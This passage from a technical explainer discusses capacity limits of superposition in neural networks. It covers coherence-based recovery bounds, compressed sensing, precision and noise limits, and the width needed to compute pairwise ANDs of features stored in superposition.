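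The limit on k applies to all active features, including those the layer does not read. Li and colleagues prove that unrelated random content in the same vector adds to the interference just as extra active features would. If the layer reads only a quarter of the active features, the required width is four times what it would be if only those features were active.

### Guarantees for every combination

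Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact test of whether cutoffs can work for every combination of up to k active features. When feature i is inactive, its reading can be as high as the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. When it is active, its reading can be as low as 1 minus the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable cutoff exists if the highest inactive reading is below the lowest active reading, which we can check directly for any given set of vectors.

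In an ETF with more than d + 1 vectors, the positive and negative overlaps are balanced enough that the test reduces to (2k − 1)μ < 1. The largest possible k is then about 1/(2μ), which is of order √d. For example, the 276 lines in 23 dimensions have a coherence of 1/5, so at most two features can be active.

The same test gives k = 32 for a Kerdock set in 4,096 dimensions, one more than the simple coherence guarantee, even though a Kerdock set is not an ETF. For directions with normally distributed coordinates, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that k is at least of order √(d/ln N) and at most of order √d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, their bounds only narrow k to between 2 and 215. The earlier total-overlap argument gives a tighter upper bound of 65.

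The worst combinations of active features can be much harder to recover than typical ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features stored in 25 dimensions along an equiangular tight frame with a coherence of 1/7. The coherence test guarantees recovery of only up to three active features, but in their example a single cutoff of 6/7 identifies all six active features.

In 4,096 dimensions, however, accepting some failures allows only a few more active features. A Kerdock set works for every combination of 32 active features, while random directions with a cutoff of 1/2 work for most combinations of 37. The difference grows with the width d because the number for the Kerdock set is proportional to √d and the number for random directions is proportional to d. In 65,536 dimensions, the numbers for a million features are 128 and 593.

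Compressed sensing can handle more active features by searching for a sparse solution. Among all feature values that would produce the observed h, the decoder chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Shi and colleagues explain that, for suitable random directions, this recovers every combination of k active features exactly at a width of order k ln(N/k). For typical combinations of nonnegative features without noise, Li and colleagues cite a required width of about 2k ln(N/k), which allows roughly 250 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions. However, the decoder must solve an optimization problem for every input, whereas a network layer computes only one round of inner products and a simple nonlinear function.

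### Limits from precision and noise

With unlimited precision, the dimension alone does not limit the number of features, because the binary digits of a single number could record any number of on-or-off features.

Li and colleagues describe a less obvious code that a simple cutoff can read. Number the features from 1 to N and suppose that exactly k are active. For the active set S, form the polynomial

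q(y) = product of (y − l)² over all l in S

The highest power of y always has coefficient 1, so the network only has to store the other 2k coefficients. For any feature i, q(i) is zero if the feature is active and at least 1 otherwise. Since q(i) is a weighted sum of the stored coefficients plus a constant, one inner product and a cutoff can detect the feature.

For 37 active features out of a million, this code needs only 74 dimensions. But some of the coefficients would typically have more than 400 digits, and the readout would have to combine them accurately enough to tell 0 from 1. Unlike superposition, the code also does not add up one fixed direction per feature.

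Finite precision does set a limit. If every coordinate lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least δ, there are at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^d

distinguishable activation vectors. Choosing 37 active features out of a million gives about 2⁵⁹⁴ combinations, so identifying one takes 594 bits. A vector of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, about 110 times as many. Even with one bit per coordinate, this limit would allow about 310 active features.

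Noise lowers the limit. By Shannon's formula for normally distributed noise, d coordinates can carry at most (d/2) log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To carry 594 bits in 4,096 dimensions, S must be at least 0.22. In principle, some code and decoder could identify the 37 active features even if the noise had four times the signal's power.

A readout with a cutoff of 1/2 is much less tolerant of noise. Noise as strong as the signal doubles the variance of the error, which reduces the number of active features k that the readout can handle from 37 to 18. At this width, the simple readout therefore limits k more than the vector's information capacity does.

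### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer also has to compute new features from those it reads. For example, it might combine "the text is in French" and "the text is about dogs" with a logical AND, producing a feature that is active only when both are. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many such outputs a network can compute when it stores both inputs and outputs in superposition.

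The limit comes from counting the possible settings of the weights. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange N features into any order by changing only its weights. Each of the N! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, or about N log₂(N/e). A d by d matrix has d² entries, so with a fixed number of bits per entry and a fixed number of layers, N can be at most of order d²/log d. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per entry, the limit is about 12 million features.

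Adler and Shavit prove a limit of the same order for computing a list of pairwise ANDs, even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half. By contrast, the number of features a vector can store may grow exponentially with d.

They also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes M pairwise ANDs without error, using on the order of √M · log M neurons, but it assumes that at most two input features are active. For k active features, the number of neurons needed rises by a factor of order k·2^k·log N, so the construction is impractical for 37 active features.

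The limit applies to a network design that must be able to compute any list of outputs. A single fixed list can need far fewer neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues construct a layer that computes the AND of every pair of N features. There are about N²/2 outputs, but if the number of active features is fixed, the required width grows only like √N times powers of ln N. The limit doesn't apply here because the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

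In the simplest version of the construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features cause errors in some of these outputs, but averaging keeps the overall error small when few features are active.

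These results describe growth for very large N and are of little use for estimating real widths. Even if the layer receives each feature separately instead of in superposition, the bound on its width is proportional to (log N)⁸. For a million features, Shi and colleagues' version of this factor is about 25 billion.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a network may be unable to compute with two features even when cutoffs can detect both. The gap between active and inactive readings can be so small that no further layer makes the AND of the two features detectable. Their constructions therefore require small reading errors.

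They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear readout recover every pairwise AND. Finding an AND with a probe therefore does not show that training produced it or that the network uses it.

Li and colleagues consider how wide the stored vector must be if every AND has its own output unit. The unit for features i and j takes the inner product of h with wᵢ + wⱼ, which is close to 2 if both are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. The table applies their formulas to about a million features, 32 of them active. The widths are leading terms for large k, so they are approximate here.

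| Task | Width with a midpoint cutoff | Width with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every active feature | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Compute every pairwise AND correctly, with high probability | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| Bring the expected number of wrong ANDs close to zero | 8,900 | 5,900 |

Computing the ANDs directly needs more width than identifying the features because each reading contains interference from two features. The last row needs the most width because errors tend to occur together. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, its ANDs with many inactive features can all be wrong at once. Such events can be too rare to change the chance of a perfect result much, but they raise the average number of errors.

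Whether the layer works can depend on the cutoff. Li and colleagues compared two cutoffs at the same width, in simulations with about a trillion features and 1,024 active. All the ANDs were correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a cutoff close to the best value, but in only 2 with a cutoff at the midpoint.

Passing the results to a later layer is harder still. If 32 features are active, 496 of their pairwise ANDs are active too, out of about 550 billion possible ones. If the network stored every AND along its own random direction, it would need about 107,000 dimensions by the formula d = 8k ln N, so a model with a few thousand dimensions could pass on only a small selection of the ANDs.
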